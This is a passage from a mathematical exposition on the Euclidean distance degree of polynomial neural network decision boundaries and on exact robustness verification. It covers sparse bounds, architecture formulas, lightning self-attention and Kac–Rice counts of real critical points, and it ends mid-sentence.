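The ED degree therefore depends on the units of the inputs as well as on the shape of the boundary. Dividing one input by a constant, a common step in preparing data, turns a circle into an ellipse and doubles the ED degree. Scaling matters for matrices too. In Draisma and colleagues' example of finding the nearest symmetric 3-by-3 matrix of rank one, the ED degree is 3 if the distance sums over all nine entries, but 13 if it counts each off-diagonal pair only once.

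### Polynomials with few terms

The bound above uses only the degree, so it ignores missing terms. *Euclidean distance degree and mixed volume* (Breiding, Sottile and Woodcock, 2020) gives a bound that accounts for them. The exponents of each term in a polynomial are the coordinates of a point, and the polynomial's Newton polytope is the smallest convex shape that contains these points. The mixed volume combines several such shapes into one number. If $B$ has a constant term, its ED degree is at most the mixed volume of the Newton polytopes of the Lagrange equations. The two are equal when the coefficients of the terms that appear in $B$ are generic.

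The result is explicit if the Newton polytope of $B$ is a box, where the exponent of $x_i$ runs from 0 to $a_i$. The bound is then

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} k!\,e_k(a_1,\dots,a_n),$$

where $e_k$ is the sum of all products of $k$ different $a_i$. A polynomial in two variables with exponents up to 2 in each has degree 4, and the general bound for that degree is 16. The box formula gives $2\cdot4+4=12$. With three inputs and exponents of at most 1, it gives 15 where the general bound for cubics is 21.

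Lindberg and colleagues extend the result to several constraints and to objectives other than distance, under conditions on which terms occur. In one example, they minimise a linear function on a cubic hypersurface in $n$ variables, whose equation has one cubic term, one linear term and otherwise only squares. The best general bound based on degrees is $3\cdot2^{n-1}$ critical points, but the problem has only two for every $n$.

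The same weights determine all the coefficients of a network's boundary polynomial, so these coefficients need not be generic even if the weights are. The mixed volume is still an upper bound on the ED degree, but it may not be tight. Finding the network's ED degree requires a separate calculation that uses its architecture.

### The degree of the exact answer

Besides counting candidates, the ED degree limits how complicated an exact formula for the robustness radius can be. *The Distance Function from a Real Algebraic Variety* (2018) introduces the ED polynomial, a polynomial in the squared distance $s$ whose roots are the squared distances from the input to the critical points. Its degree in $s$ is the ED degree, and its coefficients are polynomials in the coordinates of the input. For the unit circle it is

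$$s^2-2\,(\xi_1^2+\xi_2^2+1)\,s+(\xi_1^2+\xi_2^2-1)^2 .$$

The roots are $(\|\xi\|-1)^2$ and $(\|\xi\|+1)^2$, the squared distances to the near and far sides of the circle. The polynomial has twice the degree when written in terms of the distance itself. *Offset Hypersurfaces and Persistent Homology of Algebraic Varieties* (2018) proves this doubling in general for the polynomial that describes all points at a given distance from a hypersurface.

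If the network's parameters and the input are rational numbers, the ED polynomial has rational coefficients. The squared distance to a smooth nearest point is then a root of a rational polynomial whose degree is at most the ED degree. It can also be a root of a simpler one. For the two-input network and the input $(-2,0)$, the ED polynomial is, up to a constant factor,

$$(5s-8)^2\,(25s^2-134s+145) .$$

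Its smallest root is $s=(67-12\sqrt6)/25$, so the exact robustness radius is $\sqrt{67-12\sqrt6}\,/5$, or about 1.2265. Since the ED degree is 4, the equation could have been quartic, but a quadratic is enough at this input.

### Does the ED degree measure difficulty?

Alexandr and colleagues use the ED degree as an "intrinsic measure" of how complex verification is. Maxim, Rodriguez and Wang (2019), in *Euclidean distance degree of projective varieties*, call it a good indicator of the running time needed to solve the nearest-point problem exactly. *Theoretical and Numerical Analysis of 3D Reconstruction Using Point and Line Incidences* (2023) makes a narrower claim that is easier to defend, that the ED degree estimates the difficulty for exact algebraic methods.

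At a generic input, the number of complex critical points equals the ED degree, so the work of any method that lists them all must grow at least as fast as the ED degree. Lindberg and colleagues write that finding all complex solutions is currently the only way to provably find every smooth critical point. For sparse hypersurfaces with generic coefficients, Breiding and colleagues show that homotopy continuation can be set up to follow exactly one path per critical point. However, they treat every path as requiring the same amount of computation, and say that determining the actual amount is a separate research problem. The ED degree is also an upper bound on the number of isolated local minima at which a local search can stop.

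Verification doesn't require a list of critical points. Suppose the input is the origin and the constant term of $B$ is larger than the sum of the absolute values of all its other coefficients. Within distance 1 of the origin, no product of coordinates exceeds 1 in absolute value, so $B$ stays positive there, which certifies a radius of 1 against that class. A quartic in ten variables has 1,000 non-constant terms, so the check adds 1,000 absolute values. The coefficients can otherwise be generic, and the ED degree is then 118,096.

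Such a crude estimate usually fails at larger radii, but branch and bound improves it systematically. It divides the region around the input into pieces and computes a lower bound for $B$ on each. It discards a piece if the bound is positive and divides it again if not. It can approximate the distance to any desired accuracy by also discarding pieces farther away than a known tie. Its running time depends on how tight the bounds are and on the number of pieces it has to divide, which can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. But no step lists critical points, so the ED degree is not a lower bound on the running time.

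The ED degree can overstate the difficulty even of finding the exact nearest point. One example is finding the nearest matrix of rank at most $r$ to a given $n$-by-$n$ matrix. The singular value decomposition writes the given matrix as a sum of $n$ rank-one pieces, each with a size. Each critical point is the sum of $r$ of these pieces, so the ED degree is $\binom nr$, which is about $10^{29}$ for $n=100$ and $r=50$. But the nearest matrix is just the sum of the 50 largest pieces, and a computer finds it almost immediately.

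Duff proposes a finer measure for such cases, the Galois width. He considers algorithms that do exact arithmetic and solve polynomial equations in one variable, whose coefficients may depend on the results of earlier steps. Each algorithm has a largest degree by which a single step extends the numbers available to it, and the Galois width is the smallest such value among all these algorithms. The width never exceeds the ED degree. For the low-rank matrices, it is $n$, while the ED degree is $\binom nr$. Duff also gives a surface, $x_3^4=(x_1^2+x_2^2)^3$, with ED degree 8 and a width of at most 4. Because the surface is symmetric under rotation about one axis, one can find its nearest point by taking a square root and then solving quartic equations, for which formulas exist.

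For some problems the width equals the ED degree, so every algorithm of this type must include a step of that degree. This is the closest the ED degree comes to giving a lower bound, and it applies only to exact algebraic formulas. Duff's model does not cover algorithms that approximate the distance numerically.

Complexity theory gives a limit that applies to every algorithm. Lindberg and colleagues note that polynomial optimisation is NP-hard in general, so a fast method for all cases would also solve a large class of problems that most computer scientists believe have no fast solution. That statement covers arbitrary objectives, but a short argument extends it to distances. The partition problem, which is NP-hard, asks whether one can put plus and minus signs in front of given positive integers $a_1,\dots,a_n$ so that they sum to zero. Let

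$$P(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n (x_i^2-1)^2+(a_1x_1+\dots+a_nx_n)^2 .$$

$P$ is zero at a real input only if every $x_i$ is $1$ or $-1$ and the signed sum is zero. The distance from the origin to the real zeros of $P$ is therefore $\sqrt n$ if the integers can be balanced and infinite if they can't.

A network with two hidden layers of squaring units can compute $P$ as a logit difference. The first layer computes the squares $x_i^2$ and the square $y$ of the weighted sum. The second layer squares each $x_i^2-1$ and recovers $y$ as $\tfrac14\big((y+1)^2-(y-1)^2\big)$. Since $P$ is never negative, the two classes can tie, but neither overtakes the other. Subtracting a small enough positive constant from $P$ makes the prediction change near each tie. So even deciding whether the robustness radius is finite is NP-hard for these networks.

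With one hidden layer of squaring units, the boundary has degree 2 and the ED degree is at most $2n$, so listing every critical point is feasible even for large inputs. The ED degree ranks these two kinds of network correctly in the worst case, but it can't do so for every individual boundary, because an easy problem can have a very large number of critical points, as the low-rank matrices show.

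## How does the degree depend on the network's architecture?

For a network with one hidden layer, Alexandr and colleagues answer this question with a formula. If the parameters are generic, the boundary polynomial of any two classes has

$$\text{ED degree}\;=\;d\sum_{i=0}^{m-1}(d-1)^i,\qquad m=\min\{n,h\},$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs, $h$ the number of hidden units and $d$ the power to which each unit raises its sum. This is the general bound for a hypersurface of degree $d$, with $m$ in place of $n$. A network with at least as many hidden units as inputs therefore has as many critical points as its degree allows, despite the special form of its boundary polynomial. With fewer hidden units than inputs, the count is the same as if the network had only $h$ inputs.

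### At least as many hidden units as inputs

The boundary polynomial of a network with one hidden layer is

$$B(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{h}\alpha_j\,(w_j\cdot x+b_j)^d+\beta ,$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the difference between the two classes' output weights on unit $j$ and $\beta$ is the difference between their output biases. Since $B$ has degree $d$, its ED degree can't exceed the general bound. To prove the formula for $h\ge n$, it is enough to find one network that attains the bound.

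Let the first $n$ hidden units compute $x_1^d,\dots,x_n^d$ and give any others zero weight. Then

$$B=\alpha_1x_1^d+\dots+\alpha_nx_n^d+\beta ,$$

a scaled Fermat polynomial. For $d\ge2$, its gradient is zero only at the origin, where $B=\beta$. If $\beta\neq0$ the hypersurface has no singular points, and the same gradient shows that there are no singular directions at infinity. The remaining condition is that the hypersurface is not tangent to the isotropic quadric at infinity. A tangency in direction $v$ requires $v_1^2+\dots+v_n^2=0$ and a gradient parallel to $v$, so $\alpha_jv_j^{d-2}$ must have the same value for every nonzero $v_j$. For $d=2$ that means at least two equal $\alpha_j$. For $d>2$ it fixes each nonzero $v_j$, up to a common factor and a choice of root of unity, in terms of $\alpha_j$. The sum of squares can then be zero only if the $\alpha_j$ satisfy one of finitely many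 equations, and generic $\alpha_j$ satisfy none of them.

The coefficients do have to be generic. Lee (2014), in *The Euclidean Distance Degree of Fermat Hypersurfaces*, finds that the ED degree of a Fermat hypersurface follows different polynomial formulas depending on congruence conditions. For example, Draisma and colleagues compute an ED degree of 23 for the quintic cone $x_1^5+x_2^5+x_3^5=0$, while the bound for such a cone is 25. With $\omega$ a complex cube root of 1, the cone is tangent to the isotropic quadric in the two directions $(1,\omega,\omega^2)$ and $(1,\omega^2,\omega)$, and each tangency reduces the number of critical points by one. *The Euclidean distance degree of smooth complex projective varieties* (2017) also obtains 23, using a formula that counts the distinct directions the cone shares with the quadric, which number eight here instead of the usual ten.

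For some input, the Fermat network's critical points are all distinct and simple, so a slight change in the parameters moves each point slightly and removes none. Networks close to the Fermat network therefore have at least as many critical points, and some of these networks are generic. Since the ED degree is the same for all generic parameters, it must equal the bound.

Alexandr and colleagues give a shorter proof for this case, but it has a gap. They treat the boundary of every generic network as a scaled Fermat hypersurface. When $h=n$, the coordinates $w_j\cdot x+b_j$ put $B$ in that form, but they are usually not perpendicular, so changing to them distorts distances. This can alter the ED degree, as stretching a circle into an ellipse does. When $h>n$, $B$ has more than $n$ powers and usually isn't a Fermat polynomial in any coordinates. The argument from a single network, which they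 use for deep networks, avoids both problems.

### Fewer hidden units than inputs

If $h<n$, the weight vectors $w_1,\dots,w_h$ span a subspace of $h$ dimensions. We can choose perpendicular axes $y_1,\dots,y_n$ so that the first $h$ span this subspace. This change of axes preserves distances, and in the new coordinates $B$ involves only $y_1,\dots,y_h$. Moving a boundary point along any of the other $n-h$ axes therefore keeps it on the boundary. Geometers call such a set a cylinder, after the surface $x_1^2+x_2^2=1$ in space, whose equation doesn't involve $x_3$.

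If the input has coordinates $\eta_1,\dots,\eta_n$ along the new axes, the squared distance splits into two parts:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{h}(y_i-\eta_i)^2+\sum_{i=h+1}^{n}(y_i-\eta_i)^2 .$$

The boundary equation does not restrict the coordinates in the second sum, so the only critical point of that sum is $y_i=\eta_i$. The first sum is a nearest-point problem for a network with $h$ inputs and $h$ hidden units, and the previous argument gives its ED degree.

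A verifier can use the same change of axes to shrink the problem. For a 784-pixel image and a network with ten hidden units, the nearest boundary point differs from the image only along ten directions, so the Lagrange equations for each rival have 11 unknowns instead of 785.

### How fast the count grows

The formula gives $2m$ with squares and $3(2^m-1)$ with cubes, which is 9 for $m=2$, 21 for $m=3$, 3,069 for $m=10$ and 3,145,725 for $m=20$.

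The ED degree grows exponentially only if the number of inputs and the number of hidden units $h$ increase together and $d$ is at least 3. If either is fixed while the other increases, the degree eventually stops growing. With three inputs and a cubic activation, for example, it is 3 for one hidden unit, 9 for two and 21 for three, and it stays at 21 however many more units are added. This contradicts the inference by Alexandr and colleagues, who derived the formula, that exact verification becomes exponentially harder as a network gets wider even if its other dimension stays the same. If $m$ is fixed and $d$ increases, the degree grows roughly as $d^m$, which is polynomial in $d$.

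### Deep networks that narrow to one unit

With $s$ hidden layers the boundary has degree $D=d^s$, and the general bound for that degree still applies. How close a deep network's ED degree comes to the bound depends on the widths of its layers. Alexandr and colleagues say that finding the exact ED degree is an open problem in general, but they prove formulas for two extreme cases.

In the first, the architecture is $(n,h_1,1,\dots,1,k)$ with $h_1\ge n$, so every hidden layer after the first has one unit. The input to the second layer's single unit is a polynomial $P(x)$, a weighted sum of the first layer's powers plus a bias. All later layers depend on the network's input only through $P$, so the boundary polynomial is $G(P(x))$, where $G$ is a one-variable polynomial of degree $d^{s-1}$. For generic parameters, $G$ has $d^{s-1}$ distinct complex roots, and the boundary consists of one level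 set $P(x)=\lambda$ for each root $\lambda$.

Each level set is the boundary of a network with one hidden layer and at least $n$ units, so the earlier formula gives its ED degree. The ED degree of a union is the sum of the ED degrees of its components. The total is therefore

$$d^{s-1}\cdot d\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}(d-1)^i \;=\; D\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}(d-1)^i .$$

For the architecture $(2,2,1,1,2)$ with squares, $D=8$. The formula gives 16, while a generic curve of degree 8 has ED degree 64. The boundary equation has the form $(aP^2+b)^2=c$, so the four level sets are

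$$P=\pm\sqrt{\frac{\pm\sqrt{c}-b}{a}} .$$

Each of the four values of $P$ gives a conic with four critical points. A verifier can reduce the work further by solving for these values first and discarding any that aren't real. $P$ is real at every real input, so a conic with a non-real value of $P$ has no real points and can't contain the nearest boundary point. If only two of the values are real, the verifier only has to compute eight critical points.

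### Deep networks that stay wide

In the second case every hidden layer has at least $n$ units, and the ED degree equals the general bound,

$$D\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}(D-1)^i .$$

It is again enough to find one network that attains the bound. Take a network whose hidden biases are all zero and whose first $n$ units in each layer form separate channels, in which unit $j$ receives only the output of unit $j$ in the previous layer. The channels turn $x_j$ into $x_j^d$, then $x_j^{d^2}$, and finally $x_j^D$. With generic output weights, the boundary polynomial is a scaled Fermat polynomial of degree $D$, which attains the bound.

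The two formulas diverge quickly as layers are added. With ten inputs and a squaring activation, a network with one hidden layer of at least ten units has an ED degree of 20. If all hidden layers are wide, a second raises the degree to 118,096 and a third raises it to 376,633,664. If the hidden layers after the first have one unit each, the degree is 40 with two hidden layers and 80 with three.

### Widths between the extremes

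Alexandr and colleagues computed eight further cases numerically. In the table below, $(3,[3,2])$ means three inputs and two hidden layers, of widths 3 and 2. The lower bound comes from switching off all but one unit in each later layer. This leaves a network of the width-one type, and the full network has at least as many critical points by the argument about small parameter changes. The upper bound is the general one for degree $D$.

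| Network | $d$ | $D$ | Lower bound | Computed ED degree | Upper bound |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $(3,[3,2])$ | 2 | 4 | 12 | 36 | 52 |
| $(3,[3,2])$ | 3 | 9 | 63 | 333 | 657 |
| $(3,[2,3])$ | 3 | 9 | 27 | 81 | 81 |
| $(4,[4,3])$ | 2 | 4 | 16 | 128 | 160 |
| $(4,[4,2])$ | 2 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 160 |
| $(5,[5,3])$ | 2 | 4 | 20 | 260 | 484 |
| $(3,[3,2,2])$ | 2 | 8 | 24 | 168 | 456 |
| $(3,[3,3,2])$ | 2 | 8 | 24 | 328 | 456 |

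The order of the widths affects the ED degree. With cubic activations, $(3,[3,2])$ has an ED degree of 333, while $(3,[2,3])$ has only 81. The first hidden layer of the second network has two units, so the network depends on only two linear expressions in the input. Its boundary is therefore a cylinder over a plane curve of degree 9, and such a curve has an ED degree of at most $9^2=81$. With the input reduced to two dimensions, both hidden layers are wide enough for the second formula, which gives exactly 81. The bounds in this network's row of the table are for two dimensions. For three dimensions they would be 63 and 657, and 81 would look unusually low.

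In the other networks the narrow layer comes later, so the boundary isn't a cylinder. The shortfall comes from singular directions at infinity. In $(3,[3,2])$ with squares, the two units of the second hidden layer square two quadratic polynomials $q_1$ and $q_2$, and

$$B=\alpha q_1^2+\beta q_2^2+\gamma .$$

Let $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ be the quadratic parts of $q_1$ and $q_2$. The degree-4 part of $B$ is $\alpha Q_1^2+\beta Q_2^2$, and its gradient is zero wherever $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are both zero. With three inputs this happens in four complex directions, because two conics meet in four points. No choice of weights can remove these singular directions, so the network can't attain the general bound.

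Near each of the four directions, suitable coordinates turn the boundary equation into $u^2+v^2+t^4=0$, where $t$ is zero at infinity. The Milnor number of a singularity is the number of simple critical points into which it splits under a small perturbation, and for $u^a+v^b+t^c$ it is $(a-1)(b-1)(c-1)$. If the boundary meets the isotropic quadric transversally, the number of critical points lost at each direction is the Milnor number of the boundary there plus that of its part at infinity. These are 3 for $u^2+v^2+t^4$ and 1 for $u^2+v^2$, so 4 critical points are lost at each direction and 16 in total. This leaves $52-16=36$, which matches the computed value.

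The same calculation reproduces four more rows:

- $(3,[3,2])$ with cubes has nine singular directions that cost 36 each, and $657-324=333$.
- $(4,[4,3])$ has eight that cost 4 each, and $160-32=128$.
- $(3,[3,3,2])$ has sixteen that cost 8 each, and $456-128=328$.
- $(3,[3,2,2])$ has four that cost 72 each, and $456-288=168$.

In $(4,[4,2])$ and $(5,[5,3])$ the singular directions form whole curves, which this correction doesn't cover.

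Low dimension alone can't explain the reduced ED degree. Alexandr and colleagues give it as the reason, noting that the boundary polynomials of such a network form a set of much lower dimension than the space of all polynomials of degree $D$. But a network with ten inputs and one hidden layer of ten units with activation $t^3$ has a boundary polynomial that is the sum of ten cubes of linear expressions and a constant. At most 111 numbers determine this polynomial, while a general cubic in ten variables has 286 coefficients. The network's boundary polynomial still has the maximum ED degree, 3,069.

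### Lightning self-attention

Alexandr and colleagues examine only one architecture outside the fully connected family, lightning self-attention, which is attention without the softmax. Henry, Marchetti and Kohn had studied the same map in *Geometry of Lightning Self-Attention* (2024) to find out how far its outputs determine its weights.

The input is a matrix $X$ with $t$ columns, one for each token, and $e$ rows, where $e$ is the embedding dimension. The module computes

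$$\varphi(X)=VX(X^\top AX).$$

The entry of $X^\top AX$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is $x_i^\top Ax_j$, a score for how much token $i$ contributes to the output for token $j$. The matrix $A$ has rank at most $a$, so $A=KQ^\top$, where $K$ and $Q$ have $a$ columns each. Multiplying $X$ by the matrix of scores replaces each token with a weighted sum of all the tokens, and $V$ then maps each sum from $e$ to $e'$ dimensions. A final affine map turns the $e't$ outputs into two logits. The boundary polynomial is a cubic in $N=et$ variables.

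Alexandr and colleagues computed the ED degree for many combinations of $t$, $e$, $e'$ and $a$ using monodromy, a numerical method that starts from one known critical point and finds others by varying the parameters around loops. The next table lists the largest value they found for each $N$, together with the ED degree of a generic cubic in the same number of variables.

| $N$ | Tokens $t$ | Embedding $e$ | Largest ED degree | Generic cubic |
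|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 39 | 45 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 143 | 189 |
| 8 | 2 | 4 | 479 | 765 |
| 9 | 3 | 3 | 895 | 1,533 |
| 10 | 2 | 5 | 1,155 | 3,069 |

Even the largest attention modules thus have a lower ED degree than generic cubics, by 13% at $N=4$ and by 62% at $N=10$. All the values in the table are for matrices $A$ of full rank, and lower ranks reduce the ED degree further. With two tokens, $e=5$ and $e'=1$, it is 20, 88, 183, 239 and 255 for ranks 1 to 5. With $t=e=e'=3$, it is 106 for rank 1, 738 for rank 2 and 895 for full rank.

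### Why the count stops growing with the embedding

The trends in these numbers are easier to understand after simplifying the boundary polynomial. Let $C$ be the $e'\times t$ matrix of differences between the two classes' output weights, and let $M=V^\top C$. Then

$$B(X)=\operatorname{tr}\!\left(M^\top XX^\top AX\right)+\gamma ,$$

where $\operatorname{tr}$ is the sum of the diagonal entries and $\gamma$ is the difference of the output biases. The matrices $V$ and $C$ affect the boundary only through $M$, whose rank $r$ is the smallest of $e$, $e'$ and $t$ for generic weights.

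Alexandr and colleagues observe that the ED degree no longer changes once $e'\ge t$. The formula for $B$ confirms this and shows that the ED degree stops changing at $e'=e$ if the embedding dimension $e$ is smaller than the number of tokens $t$. For example, a module with five tokens and $e=2$ has the same ED degree for every $e'\ge 2$.

The ED degree also stops changing with $e$ once $e$ exceeds $r+2a$, because the boundary is then a cylinder. $B$ depends on $X$ only through $M^\top X$, $K^\top X$ and $Q^\top X$, so each token affects $B$ only through its products with $r+2a$ fixed vectors.

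For a single token with $e'=a=1$, the boundary polynomial is a product of three linear expressions plus a constant:

$$B(x)=(m\cdot x)(k\cdot x)(q\cdot x)+\gamma .$$

Alexandr and colleagues report that the ED degree in this case is 12 for every embedding dimension from 2 upwards. This is wrong for dimension 2, where the boundary is a plane cubic and its ED degree is at most 9. A generic product of three linear expressions plus a constant attains this bound, so the value is exactly 9. Their computations don't include dimension 2, since the smallest embedding dimension they tried with one token was 4.

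The value 12 is correct for $e\ge 3$. The boundary is then a cylinder over a cubic surface in three dimensions, for which the general bound is 21 critical points. At infinity the surface approaches three planes, which meet pairwise in three singular directions. Near each direction the equation has approximately the form $u^2+v^2+t^3=0$, where $t$ is again a coordinate that is zero at infinity. Each direction lowers the count by $2+1=3$, which leaves $21-9=12$.

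### Why the count stops growing with the number of tokens

Alexandr and colleagues also attribute the behaviour at $e=1$ to cylinders. They find an ED degree of 7 with one embedding dimension, whatever the number of tokens, and explain that the boundary depends on only a few linear combinations of the input. But when $e=1$ the input is a list $x$ of $t$ numbers, and the boundary polynomial is

$$B(x)=\kappa\,\|x\|^2\,(c\cdot x)+\gamma ,$$

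where the vector $c$ contains the output weight differences and $\kappa$ is a number. The factor $\|x\|^2$ involves every coordinate, so the boundary isn't a cylinder. It is instead symmetric under all rotations about the axis $c$.

This symmetry explains the constant value. If a surface is symmetric about an axis, its gradient at any point lies in the plane through that point and the axis. The Lagrange equations then force every critical point into the plane that contains the axis and the input. With $p$ measured along the axis and $q$ perpendicular to it, the boundary in this plane is the cubic curve

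$$\kappa\,p\,(p^2+q^2)+\gamma=0 ,$$

for any $t\ge2$. The bound for a plane cubic is 9. Like the circle, this curve approaches infinity in both isotropic directions, $(1,i)$ and $(1,-i)$, and it loses two critical points. That leaves 7.

A similar symmetry exists for larger embeddings. Let $R$ be a rotation that mixes the tokens. Replacing $X$ by $XR$ doesn't change $XX^\top$, and it doesn't change $B$ either if $R$ leaves the $r$-dimensional row space of $M$ fixed. For a generic input, the Lagrange equations then imply that all critical points lie in a subspace equivalent to a module with $r+e$ tokens. The ED degree must therefore be constant once $t\ge r+e$.

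The computed values agree with the thresholds of $r+2a$ for the embedding and $r+e$ for the tokens. In the table below, either $e$ or $t$ increases from 2 to 5 while the other settings stay fixed. A dash means that Alexandr and colleagues report no value.

| Dimension varied | Fixed settings | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Must be constant from |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $e$ | $t=2,\ e'=1,\ a=1$ | 17 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 3 |
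| $e$ | $t=2,\ e'=2,\ a=1$ | 28 | 49 | 56 | 56 | 4 |
| $e$ | $t=2,\ e'=1,\ a=2$ | 33 | 67 | 85 | 88 | 5 |
| $t$ | $e=2,\ e'=1,\ a=1$ | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 | 3 |
| $t$ | $e=2,\ e'=1,\ a=2$ | 33 | 39 | – | 39 | 3 |
| $t$ | $e=2,\ e'=2,\ a=1$ | 28 | 46 | 50 | 50 | 4 |

The thresholds also explain why, as Alexandr and colleagues noticed, the ED degree generally grows faster with the embedding dimension than with the number of tokens. For example, with $N=10$ and $e'=a=2$, it is 117 for five tokens and $e=2$, but 481 for two tokens and $e=5$. If $e$ is fixed, neither $r$ nor $a$ can usefully exceed it, so the ED degree stops growing at $2e$ tokens at the latest. If $t$ is fixed and $a$ increases along with $e$, the threshold for the embedding dimension rises too, so the ED degree can keep growing.

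### Structure in the coefficients

Alexandr and colleagues describe the attention boundaries as sparse, meaning that their polynomials lack many possible terms, and take the low ED degrees as evidence that this sparsity helps. They suggest comparing these degrees with the sparse bound of Lindberg and colleagues as well as with those of generic cubics.

That comparison wouldn't help for modules with two tokens, which include four of the five largest cases above. Every cubic term in $B$ contains two entries from one token and a third entry from any token. With only two tokens, any three entries include two from the same token, so for generic weights all the cubic terms are present (220 of them in ten variables). The absence of linear and quadratic terms doesn't lower the bound, because the scaled Fermat polynomials also lack them and still attain the maximum. A bound based only on which terms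 occur is therefore 3,069 for every module with two tokens and $e=5$, including the one with $e'=a=1$, whose ED degree is 20. The reduction has to come from relations that the matrices $M$ and $A$ impose among the coefficients.

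## How many of the critical points are real?

The nearest point on the decision boundary must be a real critical point or a real singular point, but most critical points may be non-real, as 14 of the 16 are in the quartic example. Unlike the ED degree, the number of real critical points can differ between two generic networks and between two generic inputs to the same network. Alexandr and colleagues fix the input and average this number over random networks. They also fix the network and track how the number changes as the input moves.

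### The Kac–Rice formula

In the 1940s Mark Kac and Stephen Rice developed a formula for the expected number of zeros of a random function. For a function $f$ of one variable and an interval $U$, it is

$$\mathbb E\,[\text{number of zeros in }U]=\int_U \mathbb E\big[\,|f'(x)|\;\big|\;f(x)=0\,\big]\;p_{f(x)}(0)\,dx ,$$

where $p_{f(x)}(0)$ is the probability density of the value $f(x)$ at zero. To see where the integrand comes from, take a very short interval of length $dx$ around $x$. If $f$ has slope $s$ there, it has a zero in the interval only when $f(x)$ is in a range of width $|s|\,dx$ around zero. This happens with probability $|s|\,p_{f(x)}(0)\,dx$. Averaging over the slopes that occur when $f(x)=0$ and adding up all the short intervals gives the integral.

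The formula extends to systems with as many equations as unknowns, where the determinant of the matrix of partial derivatives replaces the slope. Critical points are solutions of such a system, so the formula can count them. *What is... Random Algebraic Geometry?* (2024) uses it to find the density of the critical points of a function on a random hypersurface, and *Expected local topology of random complex submanifolds* (2022) proves a version for the zero sets of Gaussian random fields.

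Theorem 3.10 of Alexandr and colleagues applies it to the distance from an input $\xi$. Let $B$ be a random boundary function and $H$ its matrix of second derivatives. The expected number of real solutions $(x,\lambda)$ of the Lagrange equations, with $\lambda\ne0$, is

$$\int |\lambda|^{-n}\;p_x\!\Big(0,\tfrac{x-\xi}{\lambda}\Big)\;\mathbb E\Big[\,\big|\nabla B^{\top}\operatorname{adj}(I-\lambda H)\,\nabla B\big|\;\Big|\;B=0,\ \nabla B=\tfrac{x-\xi}{\lambda}\Big]\,dx\,d\lambda .$$

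Here $p_x$ is the joint density of $B(x)$ and $\nabla B(x)$. The second factor measures how likely $x$ is to be on the boundary with a gradient of the direction and length that the Lagrange equations require. The expectation is the average size of the determinant. It contains the adjugate, which for an invertible matrix $M$ is $\det(M)\,M^{-1}$.

The theorem holds for any random function that is smooth enough, provided that the densities exist, double critical points have probability zero and the integral converges. The integral is hard to evaluate because it requires the joint distribution of the value, the gradient and the second derivatives at every $x$. For most random networks, nobody knows that distribution explicitly.

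### Very wide networks with random weights

The distribution becomes manageable if the network has one hidden layer, random weights and very many hidden units. Alexandr and colleagues consider

$$f_m(x)=\frac1{\sqrt m}\sum_{i=1}^m a_i\,(w_i\cdot x+b_i)^d ,$$

where $m$ is the number of hidden units. All the parameters are independent normal variables with mean zero. The $a_i$ and $b_i$ have variance 1, and each entry of $w_i$ has variance $1/n$.

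The vector of values of $f_m$ at any finite set of inputs is a scaled sum of independent terms with the same distribution, so by the central limit theorem the values become jointly normal as $m$ grows. The limiting random function is therefore a Gaussian process, known as the neural network Gaussian process. Its mean is zero, so the covariance between its values at pairs of inputs determines it completely. Its derivatives are also normal, and differentiating the covariance gives their joint distribution.

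The boundary polynomial is the difference of two logits that share the same hidden units. If the output weights of both logits are independent standard normal variables, the differences between the weights are independent normal variables with variance 2. This multiplies the random function by $\sqrt2$ and doesn't move its zeros, so $f$ can represent the boundary polynomial. The model has no output biases.

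### The mean for one input

With one input variable, the boundary consists of the real zeros of $f$. Every simple zero is a critical point, whatever the input's value, and a polynomial of degree $d$ has $d$ complex zeros, so the question is how many of them are real on average.

Alexandr and colleagues find the answer by differentiating the covariance. A change of variable gives it more quickly. Write $x=\tan\theta$ with $\theta$ between $-\pi/2$ and $\pi/2$. Each hidden unit then computes

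$$w_ix+b_i=\sqrt{1+x^2}\;Z_i,\qquad Z_i=w_i\sin\theta+b_i\cos\theta ,$$

before taking the power. Hence $f(x)=(1+x^2)^{d/2}\,g(\theta)$, where $g$ is the sum of the terms $a_iZ_i^d/\sqrt m$. The factor in front is positive, so $f$ and $g$ have the same zeros.

The pair $(w_i,b_i)$ has a rotationally symmetric distribution. Shifting $\theta$ rotates the pair, which leaves the distribution of $g$ unchanged, so the expected density of zeros is the same at every angle. To calculate it, note that $Z_i$ and its derivative $w_i\cos\theta-b_i\sin\theta$ are independent standard normal variables. The moments of the normal distribution give

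$$\operatorname{Var} g=1\cdot3\cdot5\cdots(2d-1),\qquad \operatorname{Var} g'=d^2\cdot1\cdot3\cdots(2d-3),$$

so $\operatorname{Var}g'/\operatorname{Var}g=d^2/(2d-1)$. In the Gaussian limit $g$ and $g'$ are independent at each angle, because they are uncorrelated. The condition $g=0$ in the Kac–Rice formula therefore has no effect on the slope. The mean of $|g'|$ is $\sqrt{2\operatorname{Var}g'/\pi}$ and the density of $g$ at zero is $1/\sqrt{2\pi\operatorname{Var}g}$. Their product is

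$$\frac1\pi\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}g'}{\operatorname{Var}g}}=\frac1\pi\cdot\frac{d}{\sqrt{2d-1}} .$$

Since $d\theta/dx=1/(1+x^2)$, the density of real zeros on the original line is

$$\rho(x)=\frac{d}{\sqrt{2d-1}}\cdot\frac1{\pi(1+x^2)} .$$

The second factor integrates to 1, so the mean number of real zeros is $d/\sqrt{2d-1}$ (Proposition 3.12 of Alexandr and colleagues). On average, half of the real zeros are between $-1$ and $1$.

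| Degree $d$ (complex zeros) | Mean number of real zeros | Share |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 1.15 | 58% |
| 3 | 1.34 | 45% |
| 5 | 1.67 | 33% |
| 13 | 2.60 | 20% |
| 41 | 4.56 | 11% |

For $d=2$ the mean determines the whole distribution. A quadratic has either two real zeros or none, except with probability zero, so the probability of two is half the mean, which is $1/\sqrt3$, or about 58%. In the other 42% of these random networks, the two classes never tie and the robustness radius is infinite.

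Alexandr and colleagues also simulated the one-input case with 20,000 hidden units and 1,000 samples, and report that the average counts for different degrees confirm the formula. The sample is large enough for a meaningful test, since for $d=2$ it estimates the mean to within about 0.06.

Much narrower networks behave differently. With two hidden units, a zero requires

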